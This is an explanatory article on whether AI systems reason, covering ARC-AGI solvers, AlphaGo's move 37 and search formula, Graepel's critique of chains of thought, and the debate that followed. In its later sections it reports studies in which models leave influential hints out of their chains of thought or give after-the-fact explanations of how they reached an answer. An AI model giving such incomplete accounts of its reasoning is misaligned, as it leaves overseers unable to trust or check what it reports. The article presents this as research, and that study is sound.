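The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Even so, the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 nearly quadrupled in a year, and contest entries have to run on limited hardware. Chollet had stressed that intelligence means learning new skills efficiently, so solving the puzzles with little computation matters as much to his argument as solving them at all.

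### A solver without neural networks

AlexNot, which contains no neural network, is the purest recent version of the program-synthesis approach. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, as Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. For instance, a few words can describe a 400-square checkerboard as alternating black and white, without listing all 400 entries. AlexNot keeps a population of candidate programs and repeatedly changes the better ones, guided by hand-written detectors for simple patterns.

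Its score of 13.3% on the public puzzles is about the same as the third-place score in the 2025 contest, though the contest used private puzzles. It took 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle and cost over 5,000 times less than the contest entries. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's neural solver, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two methods evidently solve partly different puzzles.

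AlexNot shows that a system can build an explicit model from two or three examples without training. But it failed on most of the ARC puzzles, and its designers had supplied the basic concepts that the puzzles use. Case and Danger see AlexNot as evidence that adding more symbolic reasoning could make AI cheaper and easier to check, though they do not want AI to go back to purely symbolic methods.

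### Language models that build models as they go

Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given 1 → 5, 2 → 7 and 4 → ?, a model can work out the rule 2x + 3 and answer 11. Training produces a network that can infer rules from examples, and the network infers this particular rule only when it processes the prompt.

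Chollet replies that the network only retrieves a rule it has memorized. Experiments on small transformers suggest that whether this is true depends on how the network was trained. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on tasks that each had their own hidden linear formula. After training on a small number of formulas, a network treated new examples as if those were the only formulas possible. After training on enough different ones, it learned formulas it had never seen. Retrieval therefore describes networks trained on too little variety well, but not all networks. However, all the new formulas were linear, so the experiment does not show that a network can learn a completely new kind of rule.

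Frieder's agents go further by writing their models down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how a language model plays an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game. The language model forms a hypothesis about the rules, tests it with a short series of actions, and records in files which rules it has confirmed or rejected. It also saves reusable code. Its weights are not trained on the test games. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write and test programs, and another inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

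This is close to both what the critics say a general reasoner must do and the combination that Chollet recommended. He was right that explicit programs and exact tests would be valuable, but wrong to expect that a language model by itself could only retrieve, since in these systems the language model proposes the programs. People still designed the procedure, and Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices, none of which was enough alone.

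Another system, Tycho, can build a runnable model of each game, try to prove it wrong and use it to plan. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists its score as 100%. The score is weaker evidence because Tycho's makers reported it themselves and the games were public.

Memory explains some of the earlier failures. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at these simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when the text became too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but Sol completed all six with the new settings. The weights were the same in both cases, so Sol had failed because it was losing what it had worked out, not because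 the range of models it could learn was too small. Thomas said language models have a similar problem between conversations.

ARC puzzles are still an easier test of model building than science, because their rules combine ideas that people already have and a solver can check a guess within seconds. In the wet street example, a language model can add a variable for the colour of the water because the neighbour mentions dye. Thinking of a cause that nobody has mentioned is harder, and inventing a concept such as the gene, which biologists needed before they could say what to look for, is harder still. Python can express a model that uses any such concept, but there are far too many to try them all. The open question is therefore more about whether training gives a system good enough judgement to search the range of models than whether that range is large enough.

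## Do the written steps amount to reasoning?

A language model trained by reward may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and the text usually reads like someone working through the problem. In autumn 2026 Thore Graepel, who helped build the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that this is not reasoning. His example of real reasoning is a move AlphaGo played ten years earlier. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises the article and the dispute that followed.

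### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line, where professionals hardly ever play at that stage, and some people watching suspected a bug. Lee took more than 12 minutes to respond and went on to lose (Dean 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). The engineers estimated that a human had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move.

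The estimate came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from human games to predict what a strong player would do. If AlphaGo had simply played the network's favourite, it would have played something else. It chose the move by search, trying out thousands of possible continuations and rating the positions they led to. In the formula that DeepMind published for this search, each possible move has a score:

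score = Q + 5P√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the continuations tried after the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. N is the number of continuations tried from this position, and n is the number that began with the move. The search next tries the move with the highest score, and when the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

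Suppose there are only two moves. The ordinary one has a P of 0.9999 and a steady Q of 0.10. The strange one has a P of 0.0001, and its Q starts at 0 because the search has not tried it. The ordinary move's score is far higher at first, but the strange move's score grows with √N and overtakes it after about 58,000 continuations. If the strange move's results average 0.30, the search will try it almost every time from then on. The policy network determines which moves the search tries first, and its influence fades as results come in.

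Graepel's account is right, but learning contributed more to the move than the contrast with search suggests. Much of Q came from another trained network, which estimated how promising a position was. The policy network was predicting human play, and it was right that humans don't play move 37. A network with a different training target can do better. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network to imitate the choices of the program's own search. In 2017 the company reported an Elo rating of 3,055 for this network playing without search, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero with search. So a network can learn to guess much of what a search would find, though search still added more than 2,000 points.

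### Three complaints and a proposal

Graepel uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. AlphaGo's networks were its System 1 and its search was its System 2. Graepel argues that a language model is an enormous System 1. He accepts that writing out steps improves its answers, especially in mathematics and programming. But the same next-token prediction produces every step, so no separate mechanism can override the model's intuition. Yann LeCun, who also thinks reasoning requires search, praised the article.

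Graepel has three more specific complaints:

- A language model keeps no explicit record of the hypotheses it is considering, its confidence in each, the evidence for them and the questions still open. There is nothing for it to revise as information arrives, or for a person to inspect.
- Its knowledge and its way of using that knowledge are tangled together in the network's weights.
- It often makes up its explanation afterwards, having reached the answer by another route.

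AlphaGo meets this standard only in part. Its search left a tree of the continuations it considered, with a rating for each, and the search procedure was separate from the knowledge of Go. But the ratings came from neural networks, and nobody could tell from their weights why one position was better than another.

For general reasoning, Graepel wants a counterpart to AlphaGo's search tree, a record of which claims are established, doubtful, ruled out or open. Reasoning would then be a series of actions that change the record, such as drawing a conclusion, splitting up a problem or deciding which experiment to run. Language models would suggest these actions, operate tools and help assess whether the evidence supports a claim. A separate judge would value each action by how much uncertainty it removed.

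The wet street example shows how such a judge could work. Given the wet street, the probability of rain was 0.68, which leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty (a coin toss has 1 bit). If the sprinkler water is dyed blue, blue puddles (probability 0.45) would leave 0.88 bits, and clear puddles would leave none. Looking at the puddles would therefore leave an average of 0.45 × 0.88, or about 0.40 bits, and remove 0.50 bits. Hosing the street would remove none, so the judge would choose to look at the puddles.

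The calculation needs probabilities, and someone has to think of the dye first. The rules of Go determine who has won, but outside games something has to decide whether evidence supports a claim. If a language model makes many of those judgments, its errors will get into the record. They would at least be visible there, so a doctor who disagreed with a diagnosis could find the faulty premise. Graepel acknowledges that the open world is much harder than Go, because a reasoner sees only part of the situation and may not know what its actions will do.

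Graepel also has a company to promote. He left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and co-founded Metis Reasoning in London to build systems of this kind. *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's white paper's claim that there are problems "no amount of scaling can solve". The design draws on the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who analysed inquiry as a series of well-chosen questions. *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Metis is said to be raising a large round of venture capital.

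When asked online why DeepMind had not supported the research, Graepel answered that the leading laboratories were betting on scaling and that radical ideas can be harder to pursue in a large organisation. DeepMind claims AlphaGo's legacy too. Its head, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the breakthrough still informs the company's work towards AGI. DeepMind has also combined language models with search and proof checkers, so it is not betting on scaling alone.

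### Whether people would pass

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, replied on X that all three complaints also apply to people, and asked whether he could be said to reason by that standard.

Psychologists have good evidence for his point about explanations. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position.

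Graepel answered that people reason badly unaided, much better with pen and paper, and really well only when they strictly follow the scientific method. He said the important thing is to structure the process instead of following a stream of consciousness. Duvenaud replied that, by Graepel's definition, language models with similar tools would then reason, and asked whether Graepel was planning to build such models.

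Graepel's design relies on language models to propose steps, and an ordinary language model already writes the record that Frieder's agents keep in their files. The complaint that such a record is missing therefore applies to a language model used by itself, and engineers can answer it without inventing a new kind of network. They may still need a separate judge, because otherwise the model that wrote a mistaken note may also be the one that checks it.

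Another commenter on X pointed out that pen and paper extend a person's working memory but do not create the ability to reason. That is a problem for Graepel's answer. Someone who could not reason at all would not know what to write down, so if a language model uses its notes well, some of the reasoning must come from the model.

机器之心 also describes a sharper exchange with a user who thought language models had succeeded at too much for the question to matter. Graepel asked whether they were reliable where nobody can verify the answer, whether they had produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the user would let one decide their medical treatment. The user conceded the models could not do this yet, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods rather than the models' design. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came three weeks later. It was an important new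 result, but it was a theorem that a program could check, so it does not answer any of Graepel's three questions.

### Whether the steps cause the answer

Experiments can test the charge that language models make up their explanations. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that it must end in 5. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That explanation came after the answer and could not have caused it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the answer can depend on it, but it may still leave out what actually determined the answer.

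Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

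"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" also tested training that rewards only the final answer. The share of chains that mentioned the hint rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. This reward doesn't penalise a chain for leaving out an influence, so there is little reason to expect more of the same training to make the chains complete. The experiment shows that chains of thought are unreliable reports, but not that the steps they contain are unused, because a model can be swayed by a hint and still use its written arithmetic.

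A more direct test is to alter a step and see what happens to the answer. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, did this with 13 language models, the largest roughly a thousand times the size of the smallest. They altered the steps in partial solutions to mathematics problems, then had the models complete the solutions. Inserting a mathematical error lowered the small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%. Leaving out steps lowered it by about 10%, and adding unnecessary ones by at most 6%. Small models evidently use the content of the steps, because if the text only filled space, an error would have done no more harm than an unnecessary step.

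Larger models lost much less accuracy to mathematical errors, which has two possible explanations. They may have read the faulty step, detected the mistake and corrected it, as a good reasoner would. Or they may have computed the answer internally and made little use of the step. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but the rest of the chain might. If later steps recalculate the wrong number, the model has read the faulty step.

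Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a result that favours the sceptics. In 2025 researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied leading open models trained to reason. They found that between 30% and 60% of the models' steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half of the steps barely lowered performance.

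A written step can be part of the reasoning even if deleting it does not change the answer. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68, and then checks it as 240 + 168. Both give 408. Deleting either calculation changes nothing because the other remains, but the answer may depend on having at least one of them. The same is true of dead ends. A solver that tries factoring, fails and switches to another method could reach the same answer with the failed attempt deleted, but it did not know beforehand which method would work. If reasoning is search, it has to include some steps that the final answer does not need.

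### Steps that mean nothing

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is among the most persistent critics of the idea that chains of thought are a form of thinking. In a 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM, he argued that language models mostly retrieve approximate matches from their training text. He compared testing them to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round, a question that once tested reasoning but now mainly tests whether the candidate has practised interview questions. His evidence included GPT-4's results on Blocks World puzzles. The model solved about 30% of them, but far fewer when his group renamed the blocks and actions, a change that makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

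Training by reward changed those results considerably. In 2024 Kambhampati's group found that an early version of o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The remaining gap shows that familiar wording still helped, but the model would not have solved half of the disguised puzzles by retrieval alone.

His group then tested whether a network relies on the meaning of the steps it writes. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and others trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the record of a search by a standard path-finding algorithm, and the resulting path. The algorithm has exact rules, so a program could check every step of the records the networks wrote. The networks sometimes wrote an invalid record and then a correct path. In the crucial experiment,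 the researchers trained a network on mazes paired with records from other mazes. It performed about as well as one trained on the right records, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

Writing a record therefore helped these networks, but not because of its information about the maze. The extra computation may have been part of the reason, since a transformer does some work for every token. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small networks to write rows of dots before answering, and the dots let the networks solve puzzles about sums of numbers that they could not solve when they answered immediately.

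Dots can't always replace written steps. Because they are the same for every problem, they give the network more room to calculate in parallel but don't let it pass a result from one stage to the next. Tokens that do carry results forward don't have to mean the same thing to the network as to a reader, but the answer must depend on them. The maze experiment therefore shows that steps can help without being true, in small networks trained to imitate a single kind of record. It gives little reason to think that the arithmetic in a long mathematical solution has no effect on the answer, and the fact that performance fell when Aravindan and Kejriwal changed numbers is evidence that it does have an effect.

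### Three ways to define reasoning

Much of this dispute depends on what "reasoning" means. On one definition, a system reasons if it gives good answers to a wide range of questions that call for inference. Rothschild's modest standard for general reasoners is close to this. This definition makes the chain of thought irrelevant, since a model that wrote only dots would qualify if its answers were good enough. The problem, as with the manhole covers, is that a system can give good answers by looking them up. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held a sensible conversation by finding every reply in a gigantic table. It would pass any test of its answers, but the intelligence would belong to whoever had filled in the table. No real machine could store such a table, so good answers to new and varied problems are still fair evidence that a system is doing more than looking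 them up.

Graepel defines reasoning as a process that requires explicit beliefs that change in response to evidence. Others compare the process with human reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not reason as humans do. A system that does not reason as humans do could still reason in some other way.

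Kempt and Lavie argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the written steps can amount to reasoning. They claim that many reasoning tasks don't require manipulating symbols with understanding, which has long been taken as the model of reasoning. A language model can solve problems by imitating a person thinking aloud, so they count this as reasoning, though of a brittle kind that lacks common sense and a connection to the world. They also think language models should no longer be described as "stochastic parrots", which repeat likely combinations of words without grasping their meaning.

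John Searle made the classic contrary argument in 1980, writing that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so there is no reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything. The comparison works less well for arithmetic than for rain, whose effects are physical. A machine that simulates adding 36 and 59 has produced their sum, and a valid proof is valid whatever wrote it. Searle's objection still holds if reasoning includes conscious understanding, but then no test of problem-solving could settle whether a machine reasons.

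In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning by the computation performed, as a search whose length depends on the problem. A single pass through a fixed number of layers therefore does not qualify, however good the answer, but a chain of thought can if later steps depend on earlier ones. The experiments with altered steps are directly relevant to this definition, though they would be irrelevant to one based on results. The steps need not be in readable English or mention every influence on the answer.

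The definitions classify the same systems differently:

| System | Good answers | Explicit, inspectable record | Search of variable length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT after training on logic problems | Only on familiar problems | No | No |
| AlphaGo | In Go | In part | Yes |
| Language model answering at once | On many questions | No | No |
| Language model with a long chain of thought | On more questions | No | Yes, if later steps depend on earlier ones |
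| Frieder's agents with their files | On most of the puzzles they faced | In part | Yes |
| Person doing a long sum in their head | Usually | No | Yes |

Graepel disagrees with Kempt and Lavie mainly about what "reasoning" means. They agree that language models produce plausible steps, that these steps often help, and that the process is brittle. The answer to Duvenaud's question also depends on the definition. People reason unaided by the third standard but mostly do not by Graepel's, which describes careful science better than everyday thought.

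Graepel argues that in medicine, engineering and science, how a system reached its conclusion matters as much as the conclusion, because people have to find out what went wrong when the system fails. A chain of thought that omits a decisive hint three times out of four is a poor basis for doing so, whether or not it counts as reasoning. People do not need a faithful account of how the model found an answer if they can check the answer independently, as they can with a formal proof.

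The other substantive disagreement is whether further training can make language models reliable on tasks where no checker exists, or whether they need a separate judge like the one Metis proposes. One way to test this would be to ask a language model questions whose answers only become known later, with and without such a judge, while keeping its tools, notes and computing time the same. If the judge made no difference, Duvenaud would be right that tools are enough.
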